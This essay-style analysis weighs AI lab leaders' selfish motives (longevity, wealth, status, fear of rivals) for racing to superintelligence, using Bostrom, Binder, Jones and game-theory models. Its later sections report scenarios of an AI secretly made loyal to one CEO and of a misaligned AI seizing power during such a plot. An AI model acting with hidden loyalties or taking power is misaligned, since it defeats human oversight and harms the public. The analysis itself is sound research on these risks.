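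He also models a developer who doesn't know the risk but can run tests. The developer launches early if the system keeps passing and waits if it keeps failing, which is better than fixing any date in advance. This strategy works only if the developer is willing and able to act on a failed test.

For a lab leader in a race, that condition is hard to meet. Bostrom thinks a developer who is ahead could use its lead for safety work, and that this kind of pause has fewer drawbacks than a government ban. But he adds that it is unclear who is ahead, and that any lead is only a few months. A leader who needs a 1.3-year pause for their own survival but has a three-month lead can't get the rest alone. Once rivals catch up, they may launch without pausing, and the leader would then face whatever risk those rivals accepted.

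### Why a selfish person launches earlier than humanity should

Bostrom cites an older and simpler model by Binder, *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021), which makes it easy to compare a selfish person with humanity as a whole. The aim in Binder's model is to maximise the chance of reaching a world with an aligned superintelligence. Three numbers matter:

- p, the risk of catastrophe if the launch happens now
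- h, the yearly hazard of waiting, meaning the chance that something else ends the story first
- g, the yearly rate of safety progress

Waiting a short time improves the odds of a safe launch by g × p per year. It also costs h × (1 − p) per year, because the other hazard may strike first, and that is a loss only in cases where the launch would have gone well. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the gain is larger than the cost. They are equal when g × p = h × (1 − p), and solving for p gives the risk at which to launch:

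p = h / (h + g)

The best time to launch can be different for a selfish person than for humanity, even if p and g are the same, because h differs. For humanity, h is the yearly chance of extinction from other causes, such as engineered pandemics, while for a selfish person it is the yearly chance of their own death. The table assumes that safety improves by 10 per cent a year, and the hazards are illustrative.

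| Whose survival counts | Yearly hazard of waiting | Launch when the risk has fallen to |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's | 0.1% | 1% |
| One person's, at a low death rate | 1% | 9% |
| One person's, at the death rate in Bostrom's model | 2.5% | 20% |

If the risk today is 20 per cent, the person in the last row should launch now, while humanity should wait nearly 30 years. Humanity would almost certainly survive the wait, but individuals would die during it, and a selfish person wouldn't count humanity's survival after their own death as a success.

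#### A leader in their forties

Bostrom's death rate of 2.5 per cent a year is an average over a whole remaining lifetime. Real death rates climb with age, roughly doubling every eight or nine years in adults. Altman and Amodei are both in their early forties, and a healthy man of that age in a rich country has perhaps a 0.3 per cent chance of dying this year. At that rate, Binder's formula gives a launch risk of 3 per cent instead of 20.

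A death rate that rises with age makes the best delay much longer. If the risk from launching superintelligence starts at 20 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, the best delay is 8 months with Bostrom's constant death rate. With a death rate that starts at 0.3 per cent and doubles every eight and a half years, the best delay is about 11 years, and the risk at launch is about 6 per cent. The person's remaining life expectancy without superintelligence is similar in the two cases, at 40 and 35 years. The delay is longer in the second case because most of the danger of dying comes later, so waiting through one's forties adds little risk of death.

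A healthy leader of that age who wants to live for centuries therefore has a strong selfish reason to delay, if the delay makes superintelligence safer. The survival motive gives people reason to hurry if they are old or ill, or if they think safety research is not making progress.

#### When better safety leads to an earlier launch

Binder concludes from the gap between the two launch points that publishing a safety technique could raise the total risk to humanity. This would happen if the technique made the system safe enough for a selfish developer to launch but not safe enough for humanity.

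Suppose the risk is 30 per cent. A selfish developer with the 2.5 per cent death rate holds off, because they will launch only once the risk falls to 20 per cent. Then someone publishes a technique that cuts the risk to 18 per cent, and the developer launches at once, although for humanity's sake they should have waited until it fell to 1 per cent.

Whether the technique did harm depends on what would have happened without it. At 10 per cent progress a year, the developer would have reached a 20 per cent risk in about four years and launched anyway, so the technique reduced the risk from 20 to 18 per cent. It increased the risk only if something would have stopped the developer during those four years, such as an international agreement that held everyone to a stricter standard. Binder's warning applies mainly when effective regulation is coming. Otherwise, sharing safety techniques still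 looks like a good idea.

### Killing 97 per cent to extend the lives of 3 per cent

In a footnote to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom writes that the probability of catastrophe can also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies at launch. A critic in the discussion of the paper argues that, if so, the simple model under which a 97 per cent risk of killing everyone is acceptable would also justify killing 97 per cent of people for certain so that the other 3 per cent could live for 1,400 years. Nearly everybody would call that monstrous. The critic adds that the original gamble is even worse than the certain killing for anyone who cares about future generations, because the surviving 3 per cent could have descendants, whereas the gamble has a 97 per cent chance of leaving nobody alive.

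Bostrom replied that he hadn't meant to show that a 97 per cent risk is acceptable. The simple model shows only that launching raises life expectancy at any risk up to that level, and it leaves out much that matters, including how the benefits and deaths are distributed. He also thought there might be reasons to treat killing a random part of the population differently from allowing technology to progress, even if the expected numbers were the same.

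The critic answered that the more elaborate models have the same problem with smaller numbers. For example, with a starting risk of 50 per cent, safety progress of 5 per cent a year and no discounting, the best time to launch is when the risk is still 32 per cent. The critic considers this equivalent to killing about a third of humanity so that the rest can live much longer.

This is a strong moral argument, but it doesn't show that a purely selfish leader would be irrational to gamble, because that leader has the same 3 per cent chance of survival in both versions and doesn't care what happens to anyone else.

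### Children, parents and future generations

Most people aren't purely selfish. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected in the same discussion that ordinary people want things a count of healthy years leaves out, such as happy lives for their children and a world that doesn't end. Bostrom agreed that caring about one's children is a reason to launch later, since the young can wait longer. But people also care about their parents, who can't wait as long, and in the paper he suggests that these two concerns might roughly cancel out.

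Concern for one's children and concern for one's parents may cancel out across a whole population, but they need not for any one leader. A leader with young children and no living parents has a reason to wait, while one with a dying parent has a reason to hurry. Neither concern extends to people who haven't been born yet.

To measure how much even mild concern for those people would change the result, another reader rebuilt Bostrom's model without discounting and assumed that people would give up 10 per cent of their life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely. With a starting risk of 20 per cent and safety progress of 10 per cent a year, the selfish optimum is a delay of 8 months, which gives a life expectancy of 1,120 years. Accepting 1,008 years instead allows a delay of 11 years, which lowers the risk of catastrophe from about 19 per cent to about 6 per cent. In every case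 where immediate launch was optimal in Bostrom's basic results, the same assumption led to a delay of at least four years.

Life expectancy changes slowly near its maximum, so a leader can delay superintelligence for years past the date that maximizes their own life expectancy and lose little. A mainly selfish leader therefore has good reason to wait much longer than a purely selfish one, unless safety research makes no progress, in which case the extra waiting achieves nothing.

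Other participants argued about whether anyone should reason from the interests of living people at all. One called it "deeply sociopathic" to treat extinction as no worse than the deaths of those now alive, and noted that any earlier generation could have used the same argument to stake everything on a tiny chance of immortality. A defender of Bostrom replied that people's behaviour shows that they care mostly about living relatives. Birth rates are falling across the world, and in one survey people asked directly didn't rate extinction as uniquely bad. The first participant thought caring less about future people was very different from not caring whether humanity ends.

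Bostrom said the perspective was worth working out, but that he wouldn't defend it as the correct one overall. A lab leader's choice depends more on which side the leader resembles than on which side is right. The falling birth rate is weak evidence of which side that is, because someone can decide against having children and still be horrified by the thought that nobody else will have any.

### Other ways to live longer

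Bostrom's headline figure assumes that the only alternative to superintelligence is an ordinary death after about 40 years. Several readers objected that medicine might extend life considerably without superintelligence, perhaps with help from AI systems that are less general and less independent.

Bostrom considers the possibility that death rates could fall before superintelligence arrives, but he doesn't estimate how likely this is. He writes that if people became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90 per cent within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence, because those 50 years would then carry no more risk of death than ten years do now. But he doubts that AI short of superintelligence would cut death rates quickly, since new treatments need long clinical trials and then take time to reach many people.

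The 97 per cent break-even risk falls considerably if other medicine might extend a leader's life without superintelligence. Suppose a leader thinks there is a 30 per cent chance of reaching the same 1,400 years that way. Their expected lifespan without superintelligence is then 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 1,400, or 448 years, and the break-even risk is 68 per cent. If the chance is 50 per cent, the break-even risk is 49 per cent. A lab leader could also improve those chances by using the company's existing models and money to research the biology of ageing.

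Brain preservation is a more speculative alternative. Cryonics companies cool a dead person's body or brain to a very low temperature in the hope that a later civilisation can revive them. Readers asked why the paper didn't discuss it, since a gamble on preservation endangers nobody else. Bostrom answered that current methods may well preserve enough, and may have for decades, but that hardly anyone signs up. He put this down to formidable social obstacles, and said that being cut off from one's own time also makes the idea less attractive.

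Those obstacles explain why preservation wouldn't save most of the world's population, but they would hardly hinder a determined billionaire. If preservation and revival have a 50 per cent chance of working, the expected loss from dying while waiting is halved, which halves the hazard h in Binder's formula. A person with the 2.5 per cent death rate should then launch at a risk of 11 per cent instead of 20.

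Brain preservation is a reason to delay superintelligence but not to give it up, since reviving anyone might require a superintelligence. A catastrophe would probably destroy the preserved brains as well. Still, a leader who claims to be racing for their own survival and hasn't looked into preservation is either very sceptical of it or racing for some other reason.

### Long life doesn't depend on winning

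The discussion so far concerns whether and when superintelligence should arrive. A lab leader faces the narrower question of whether their own company should race to build it. A cure for ageing would work just as well if a rival's superintelligence discovered it.

For someone who wants only a long and healthy life, W and L are therefore nearly equal. Winning adds almost nothing, however many centuries are at stake, so any risk added by racing is a reason to stay out. The longer that life could be, the stronger this reason is, because they lose more if racing causes a catastrophe when someone else would have won safely.

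This assumes that the winner shares the treatments. One reader of Bostrom's paper objected that they might go only to billionaires and barely change average life expectancy. That would be terrible for most people, but the head of a leading AI company would very likely be among those who could pay. A leader who fears that a rival would refuse to treat them at any price does have a reason to win, but that fear is about power as well as medicine.

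Such a leader might still join if they thought their own lab was safer than its rivals or would bring superintelligence sooner.

The value of speed depends mostly on the leader's age and health. Suppose rivals will launch superintelligence with a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe, and joining the race would bring the launch forward by two years. A healthy leader in their early forties has about a 0.6 per cent chance of dying in those two years, and an 80 per cent chance of being saved by the rivals' superintelligence if they live until it launches. For them, launching two years earlier justifies about half a percentage point of added risk. If joining adds 5 points, it would have to bring the launch forward by about 12 years to justify the risk. A seriously ill leader with a 10 per cent chance of dying each year could accept about 15 points of added risk for the same two years.

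If the leading developers are only months apart, as Bostrom says, few labs could plausibly make superintelligence arrive much sooner. A healthy leader would gain far more from making it safer. If their lab's participation would cut the risk from 20 to 18 per cent, that is worth about as much to them as superintelligence arriving six years sooner. A leader who wants above all to live for a very long time should therefore want the safest lab to win. If that lab is somebody else's, they would do better to help it than to compete with it.

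## The dominance motive: what winning would be worth, and whether the winner would keep it

If any lab's superintelligence could cure ageing, a leader who only wants a long life has little reason to care who wins. A selfish reason to win requires something only the winner gets, such as a vastly larger fortune, first place, or power over everyone else. Money is the easiest of these to quantify.

### A thousand times richer

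Suppose a leader who spends $100 million a year can take a gamble that will either let them spend 1,000 times as much, $100 billion a year, or kill them. Suppose living on $500 a year would be no better for them than death. The risk they should accept then depends on how quickly extra money loses its value to them.

Economists often assume logarithmic utility, under which every doubling of spending adds the same utility. The leader's present life is then worth ln(100 million / 500), or about 12.2, and the richer life is worth ln(100 billion / 500), or about 19.1. The break-even risk is 1 − 12.2/19.1, or about 36 per cent.

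Now suppose utility is 1 − 500/c, where c is yearly spending. This formula also gives zero at $500, but it never reaches 1. The leader's present life is worth 0.999995, so unlimited money could add only 0.000005. The break-even risk drops to about 0.0005 per cent, or 1 in 200,000.

The two formulas differ in their curvature, which economists call the coefficient of relative risk aversion. Logarithmic utility has a curvature of 1, so doubling someone's spending halves the value of their next dollar. The second formula has a curvature of 2, so doubling their spending cuts the value of their next dollar to a quarter.

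| Curvature | Break-even risk for 1,000 times more money | Yearly spending the leader would give up for life to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of death |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | $1,200 |
| 1.2 | 6.7% | $5,200 |
| 1.5 | 0.2% | $89,000 |
| 2 | 0.0005% | $17 million |

The last column helps us judge which curve could describe a real person. A one-in-a-million chance of death is about the risk of driving a few hundred miles. Nobody gives up $17 million a year to avoid one such journey, so a curvature of 2 can't be right for someone this rich. A curvature of 1 is odd too, because few people with $100 million a year would accept a 36 per cent chance of death for more money. A curvature of about 1.2 looks the least strange, though a single curve may not fit anyone over the whole range from $500 to $100 billion.

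### Jones's model of growth and extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (working paper 2023, published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024), the economist Charles Jones asks how much risk of extinction is worth taking for faster economic growth. He assumes everyone has the same consumption and faces the same risk, so his results also roughly describe one selfish person with average prospects.

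In his simpler model, AI makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year and carries a 1 per cent risk of extinction for each year that it runs. People should keep running it until

value of a year of life = growth rate / yearly risk

with the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. For the average American it is about six, because a year of life is worth roughly $250,000 and consumption is about $40,000. With these figures the right-hand side is 10, so people should stop when they are rich enough to value a year of life at ten years' consumption.

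With logarithmic utility, people should stop after 40 years, when consumption has grown 55-fold and the total risk of extinction has reached one in three. With a curvature of 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 per cent richer and the total risk of extinction has reached 4 per cent. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, they shouldn't start at all, even with logarithmic utility.

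Jones points out that rich people should be less willing to take these gambles. Under logarithmic utility, the leader who spends $100 million a year already values a year of life at 12.2 years' consumption. That is above the threshold of 10, so the leader should never switch on an AI that the average American should run for 40 years.

In his second model, people take a one-time risk of extinction when they adopt the AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and each person has a 1 per cent chance of dying each year. The table shows the highest extinction risk worth taking.

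| Curvature | Growth of 10% a year | Infinite consumption at once | Growth of 10% a year, and the death rate halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

At a curvature of 2 or more, even infinite consumption is worth only a small risk, because utility has a ceiling and the average American is already fairly close to it. Longer life changes the result far more than extra money does, because lower mortality and extinction risk are, as Jones puts it, "in the same units". An extra year of life doesn't lose its value because the person is rich.

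The contrast is even sharper for a lab leader. For someone with a curvature of 2 who consumes 2,500 times the average, Jones's formula gives a break-even risk of about 0.003 per cent for infinite consumption. If the death rate also halves, the break-even risk rises to 25 per cent. Almost all of that comes from living longer, which doesn't require winning.

A selfish person with this curvature should also be eager to pay for safety. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) starts from the $10 million value that US agencies place on an average life. At that value, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's economic output per head. In most of the cases he tests, people who care nothing for future generations should still spend at least 1 per cent of national income each year to reduce the risk from AI.

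So wealth is a good selfish reason to race only if extra money loses value to the leader unusually slowly as they get richer. A leader who races despite believing the risk is high probably wants something other than wealth.

### Status and the long future

Status depends on rank, so it may keep its value as a person gets richer. For someone very competitive, moving from second place to first might matter more than moving from tenth to second. But status has a ceiling too, since nobody can rank higher than first, and the head of a leading AI company is already close to it. On a scale where today's life is 1 and death is 0, wanting to be first could easily raise W to 1.2 or 1.5, but it is harder to see how it could raise W to 10.

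The value of controlling the long future has no obvious limit. A leader might want civilisation to follow their ideals for millions of years and value the millionth year as much as the first. But a catastrophe would destroy that same future, so its size alone doesn't justify almost any gamble. When Jones gives more weight to the distant future and leaves out the benefit of longer lives, the risk worth taking for infinite consumption falls towards zero.

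For such a leader, the decision to race depends largely on how much worse the future would be if a rival shaped it. Suppose a future under the leader's control is worth 1 and a catastrophe 0, and that, as before, the leader has a 25 per cent chance of a safe win and adds 5 percentage points to the risk by racing. Racing is then worthwhile only if the rival's future would be less than about 83 per cent as good as the leader's own, however large the future is. A leader should therefore race if they think a rival's victory would waste half the future's value, but not if they merely disagree with rivals about details.

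### Fear of living under a rival

A leader with no wish to rule anyone might still fear being ruled by someone else. OpenAI's founders discussed this fear in emails about an "AGI dictatorship". This fear lowers L, the payoff when someone else wins safely, but doesn't change W.

A small drop in L can change the decision. With the same chances and a W of only 1.1, the leader should stay out if L is 1 but race if L is below about 0.92. A person who would accept just an 8 per cent chance of death to avoid living under that rival already has an L below that threshold. Someone who would rather die than live under the rival should race if they have any chance of winning, however much risk racing adds.

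Fear of a rival's victory can therefore justify racing for people whom money wouldn't tempt, but only if they expect that victory to leave them much worse off. A leader who lost the race might lose their company and influence but remain rich, healthy and free, which some people would consider barely worse than today. They would have a much stronger reason to race against a rival who would imprison former competitors.

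### Would the winner dominate?

Everything so far assumes that winning the race brings lasting power. Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum question this in *Against racing to AGI*. Much of their argument about states also applies to companies.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI advancing through numbered levels of capability. They think domination may need a large gap, such as level 30 against level 15, whereas people who favour racing seem to assume that at some level, a lead of one level will be enough. Military strength depends on large numbers of weapons, and robotics may advance too slowly for the winner to build them quickly. It would also have to overcome its rivals' nuclear deterrents.

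They also doubt that anyone could open up such a gap. If progress gets harder at the frontier, followers can catch up more easily than the leader can pull away, partly by training their models on output from the leader's models. Rivals can also steal the leading model. Observers in 2025 generally rated AI companies' security at two or three on a five-level scale, where the top level would stop the best-resourced state attackers. A state that feared domination could also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres.

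The strongest reply is that AI could speed up AI research, with each generation building the next one faster. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who thinks a lead of only months could then be decisive, because the leader could have far superhuman systems while its rivals' systems were still roughly human-level. He expects the resulting military advantage to defeat even nuclear deterrents. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* takes a similar view of what winning would be worth and sets the payoff for second place at about zero.

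Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that such rapid progress would make people more likely to lose control of the AI. That is a good reason to fear the race, but the leader has already counted it as part of the risk of catastrophe, so it shouldn't also reduce the value of a safe win.

Whether nuclear deterrents could withstand superintelligence is still disputed. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect these deterrents. But the paper also suggests that humans speculating about this may be like gorillas wondering how people could defeat them.

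#### What these doubts do to the case for racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum express their argument as a change in payoffs. They start with the prisoner's dilemma that they think advocates of racing have in mind.

| What the two sides do | Payoff in the advocates' view | Payoff after their objections |
|---|---|---|
| You race, the other side doesn't | 4 | 3 |
| Neither side races | 3 | 3 |
| Both sides race | 2 | 1 |
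| The other side races, you don't | 0 | 0 |

The dangers of a race lower the third payoff, and doubts about domination lower the first. Racing is then no better than holding back against a rival who holds back, though it is still better against a rival who races. The authors say that only the order of the numbers matters, but the game stops being a prisoner's dilemma because racing alone and mutual restraint are both worth exactly 3. If racing alone were worth 3.1, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma again. Their reasons support lowering the first payoff, but don't show that it falls as far as 3.

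The doubts about domination are stronger for a company than for a state. A company can't threaten to retaliate against a foreign power that steals its model, and it has to obey its own government. But a leader who mainly wants status could be satisfied with much less than world domination.

### Would the leader control the winner?

Even if a lab gained a decisive advantage, its leader would still have to keep control of the lab. A government could use the law or the army to take that control away. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Manhattan Project's weapons laboratory, lost his security clearance once the US government no longer needed him and he had begun to oppose its nuclear policy.

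Boards, investors and staff have power over a leader too. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he returned within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, the company's biggest investor. He kept his job because other people wanted him to, and a leader who depends on such support is poorly placed to rule the world. A leader also needs investors to pay for the next data centre and engineers to do the work, and either group can refuse.

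Advanced AI could remove some of these checks. In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson and colleagues at the research organisation Forethought examine how a few people might use AI to seize power. Past coups needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, but AI could do their jobs instead. The paper identifies three main dangers: AI systems built to be loyal to one leader, systems with secret loyalties, and a small group having sole access to the most powerful AI. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) raises the same concern about automating the work of the state, but suggests that checks on power are more likely to survive if advanced AI spreads widely.

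Drawing on that research, Kastner (2025), in *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, describes how a takeover might happen. The chief executive of a fictional company fears that the government will push him aside. He has an unmonitored AI that never refuses a request. On the pretext of investigating spies, he persuades a few submissive employees to give him the extra access he needs, and the AI secretly makes its successors loyal to him. The President later sets up an oversight committee and takes away the chief executive's special access, but by then the company's AI already works for him. It helps persuade the government to hand over the computing power of rival American labs, and he eventually rules from behind a powerless president.

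The story depends on three conditions: one company has a commanding lead, developers can give an AI the goals they want, and nobody can reliably check what its goals are. Kastner admits that the last two are in tension. He also thinks a sufficiently concerned government could prevent this kind of takeover more easily than it could prevent misalignment.

Members of the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario, put the chance of a chief executive becoming dictator at between 2 and 20 per cent if AI itself doesn't take over. That is well below the 57 per cent implied by the open letter to lab heads. A commenter on *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* was more sceptical, and thought that without secretly loyal AI, an AI company's chance of becoming world dictator was so small that even a tenfold increase wouldn't make success likely. All these figures are guesses,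 but they are the closest available to an estimate of whether a winning leader would keep power.

#### The leader can't check the AI's loyalty

Unlike earlier plotters, a chief executive who tries to seize power this way would have to trust an AI with everything before finding out whether it was loyal or only using him. Kastner observes that the two kinds of AI would look the same from the outside.

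A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that an attempted takeover would make it very easy for a misaligned AI to seize power for itself, because the plotter would have to rely on the AI and couldn't easily use other people to control it. Secrecy and reliance on AI therefore increase both the leader's chance of dominating everyone else and the chance of catastrophe.

### The chance of keeping the prize

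Let k be the chance that a leader whose lab wins safely goes on to keep the prize. If they lose it, assume they end up no better off than if someone else had won, with a payoff of L. Winning is then worth k × W + (1 − k) × L on average. Its advantage over losing shrinks from W − L to k × (W − L), and building pays when

q × k × (W − L) > a × (L − D)

The leader in the earlier example has a 25 per cent chance of a safe win, 5 percentage points of added risk, and payoffs of 3, 1 and 0 for W, L and D.

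| k | Gain from winning, k × (W − L) | Left side | Right side | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 0.5 | 0.05 | Build |
| 20% | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.05 | Build |
| 10% | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.05 | Equal |
| 2% | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.05 | Stay out |

This leader should build at the top of the AI Futures Project's range of guesses and stay out at the bottom. The leader keeps the prize only if the lab gains a decisive advantage and the leader controls the lab, so k can be small even if neither condition is very unlikely. For example, if the first has a 40 per cent chance and the second a 25 per cent chance, k is only 10 per cent.

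A secret plan to keep the prize may not help, because it could also make racing riskier. Suppose the plan would raise k from 5 to 20 per cent. Racing would then become worthwhile if the added risk stayed at 5 percentage points, but not if the plan pushed it above 10.

The formula can undervalue winning and then losing supreme power, because a leader whose government took over the lab might still be richer and more famous than if a rival had won. If that outcome were worth 1.2 instead of 1, the leader would break even by building with no chance of keeping power, and any chance of keeping it would make building the better choice. But a leader who went to prison after a failed coup would get much less than 1.

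A leader who thinks alignment is very difficult should also expect k to be low. The AI Futures Project thinks a chief executive is less likely to take over if alignment is this difficult, because solving it would probably require the government to coordinate a slowdown, with officials watching what happens inside the labs.

A low k also gives a leader less reason to fear a rival American lab, because a government able to take the prize from one lab could take it from the other. Suppose a leader with a W of 1.1 values life under an all-powerful rival at 0.5 and life with nobody all-powerful at 1. If k is the same for both labs, the leader should race only if k is above about 29 per cent, which is higher than any of the AI Futures Project's guesses. A leader has more reason to fear a foreign rival, because the leader's own government can't take the prize from it.

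## When each side can build or pause

The analysis so far assumes that the leader's rivals will build superintelligence whatever the leader does. In reality, they face the same decision, and each side's best choice may depend on what it expects the other to do. In the simplest game of this kind, two sides each choose once whether to build or pause, without seeing the other's choice.

*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a blog post from August 2026, analyzes this game. It sets S to zero, so payoffs measure gains and losses compared with today, and W is positive and D negative. If both sides build, each is equally likely to finish first. The side that finishes first loses control of its AI with probability p, and that is a catastrophe for both sides. The first superintelligence prevents any later one, so the slower side's AI makes no difference.

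| What the two sides do | Your expected payoff | With a 5% risk | With a 20% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| You build, the other side pauses | (1 − p) × W + p × D | 50 | −100 |
| You pause, the other side builds | (1 − p) × L + p × D | −140 | −260 |
| Both build | (1 − p) × (W + L) / 2 + p × D | −45 | −180 |

The post uses illustrative values of 100 for W, −100 for L and −900 for D. L is the negative of W because the post assumes that the winner takes its gains from the loser.

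With a 5 per cent risk, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by building, whether the other pauses (50 against 0) or builds (−45 against −140). Both therefore build and get −45, although each would get 0 if both paused. With a 20 per cent risk, it is a stag hunt. Building is still better if the other side builds, but pausing is now better if the other side pauses (0 against −100).

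The post illustrates both games with the history of nuclear weapons. Building them was a prisoner's dilemma, since a country that was the only one to have them could take more from its enemy than they cost to build. Launching them is more like a stag hunt. Neither side wants to strike if the enemy would otherwise hold fire, because the enemy will retaliate. But if the enemy is about to strike anyway, striking first may destroy some of its missiles.

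### Where one game turns into the other

Against a side that builds, building is always better in this model, because it gives an even chance of winning and adds no risk. So the type of game depends only on what you should do if the other side pauses. A rival who pauses is out of the way, so building is worthwhile if p is below the break-even risk for a leader with no rivals. With S at zero and |D| as the size of the loss from catastrophe, that means

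p < W / (W + |D|)

The game is a prisoner's dilemma below this crossover and a stag hunt above it. The crossover is 50 per cent if catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, 10 per cent if it is nine times as bad, and 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad.

Two leaders of the same kind could therefore both be content to pause once the risk exceeds the break-even level worked out earlier for that kind of leader.

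The payoff from losing, L, doesn't appear in the formula because nobody can lose to a side that has paused. Fear of losing is a reason to build only if the other side builds, and in that case building is the better choice in both games. The post uses this to answer Hunter Ash, a critic of AI safety campaigns, who argues that fear of losing will make everyone build unless the risk of catastrophe is well above 50 per cent. Ash rejects the nuclear comparison because a country can own nuclear weapons without firing them, whereas building a superintelligence and "firing" it are the same act, so a side that pauses can't retaliate. Ash's 50 per cent threshold is right only if catastrophe is no worse than winning is good.

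The assumption that the slower side's AI is harmless matters more. A reader of the post proposed a "Doomsday" game, in which everyone dies if either side builds, so neither has any reason to. The author replied that the model gives this result only when catastrophe is certain, but that the result could hold for a wide range of high risks if the slower side's AI could also cause a catastrophe. In the example above, if each AI has the same independent chance of going wrong, and either one going wrong would kill everyone, then above about 11 per cent each side does best to pause even if the other builds, so neither needs to trust the other. The game is then a stag hunt only when the chance is between 10 and 11 per cent.

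### The crossover for a selfish leader

The post calls it conservative to assume that catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good. That may be true for someone who cares about humanity, but a purely selfish leader could weigh the two very differently. On Bostrom's life-expectancy figures, the leader stands to gain 1,360 years or lose 40, so the crossover probability of catastrophe is about 97 per cent.

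For that leader's crossover to fall to 10 per cent, the leader would have to regard a catastrophe as being as bad as losing 12,240 years. Everyone else's deaths together would then have to matter to the leader about 305 times as much as the leader's own. Spread over eight billion people, that is very little concern for each person, but a purely selfish leader has none. The self-interested case for restraint therefore depends on what the leader counts as lost in a catastrophe.

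A reader raised this problem in the discussion of the post. The reader first thought that even a modest chance of killing everyone would outweigh the prize, then realised that building quickly could let an individual live more or less for ever instead of dying of old age. The author replied that most decision-makers, at least in government, don't consider life extension, but that the heads of AI companies "very well might". The reader expected people to start taking life extension seriously at about the same time as extinction, because both follow fairly obviously from believing that superintelligence is possible.

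For two leaders who care only about long life, L is close to W, so the race is what game theorists call a deadlock rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Both would rather build than pause at any risk below 97 per cent. Even if a rival's victory brought the loser no extra years, both leaders would do better if both built than if both paused, as long as the risk was below 94 per cent. Such leaders would gain nothing from an agreement never to build, but they might agree to wait, since a healthy leader in their forties gains from a delay that makes superintelligence safer.

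The post assumes that both sides have the same payoffs. If they don't, the bolder side can start a race by itself. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent, and one leader's crossover is 97 per cent while the other's is 9 per cent. The first will build whatever the second does. The second would pause if the first did, but knows the first won't, and so builds too. A voluntary pause can hold only if the risk is above every leader's crossover.

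### How much trust a stag hunt needs

In a stag hunt, both sides prefer a joint pause but can still end up racing. The game has two equilibria, one where both pause and one where both build. In either one, neither side gains by changing only its own choice. A side that expects the other to build should build too, so if both expect this, both will build and confirm each other's expectations.

In the 20 per cent example, pausing is better than building by 100 if the other side pauses and worse by 80 if it builds. Pausing is therefore the better choice if you think the other side is more than 44 per cent likely to pause (80 / 180), though this threshold depends heavily on the risk.

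| Risk of catastrophe | Gain from pausing if the other side pauses | Loss from pausing if the other side builds | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 20 | 88 | 81% |
| 20% | 100 | 80 | 44% |
| 50% | 400 | 50 | 11% |

Just above the crossover, each side has to be nearly certain of the other. At much higher risks, even a distrustful side should pause.

The payoff from losing matters again here. At a 20 per cent risk, the confidence needed falls from 44 to 29 per cent if losing is no worse than today, and rises to 80 per cent if losing is as bad as catastrophe. Fear of losing can therefore make a joint pause much harder to reach, even though Ash is wrong that it makes the race a prisoner's dilemma.

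In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Katzke and Futerman argue that a race between the United States and China would be a "trust dilemma", another name for a stag hunt. They start from the assumptions behind the case for racing, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. If so, a state that saw its enemy about to succeed might attack the project. An AI able to defeat a great power's army could also destroy its makers if they lost control of it. And the few people who did control it could overthrow their own country's democracy. Both states should therefore prefer mutual restraint, and each should race only if it expects the other to.

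Katzke and Futerman give each state a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, their description of the game implies that the racer gets 2 and the other gets 0, but their printed table has these two numbers swapped. With the corrected payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that the other will hold back is more than one in nine.

Another of the paper's examples requires far more trust. Suppose the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent risk of losing control, and that there is a 20 per cent chance China will build it if the United States doesn't. Suppose it also considers Chinese dominance as bad as extinction. A state that cares only about survival would build, because 10 per cent is less than 20. It would hold back only if it were at least 90 per cent sure that China would too.

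The argument is weaker for a lab leader than for a state. A leader could die in a war or a catastrophe, so the first two dangers still count. But the third danger, a few people gaining control of the country, may be what a power-hungry leader wants. States also don't grow old, so a government has no equivalent of the 1,360 extra years. Two governments could therefore be in a stag hunt at a level of risk where their lab leaders would build whatever the other side did.

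### When a pause doesn't end the race

In the August 2026 post, a joint pause keeps things as they are. But developers might instead agree to continue building more carefully, which would still produce winners and losers.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model this kind of restraint in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper from RAND, an American research organisation. Two countries each choose a normal or an accelerated pace, and exactly one eventually develops AGI. That country receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If only one country accelerates, the slower one's chance of being first is x, which is below a half. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c, which represents the extra danger they share.

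Accelerating against a rival who doesn't raises a country's chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when that advantage is worth more than the danger:

(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

Otherwise it is a stag hunt, in which both sides accelerating is still an equilibrium. Which game it is now depends partly on the payoff from losing, B, because B appears in the formula.

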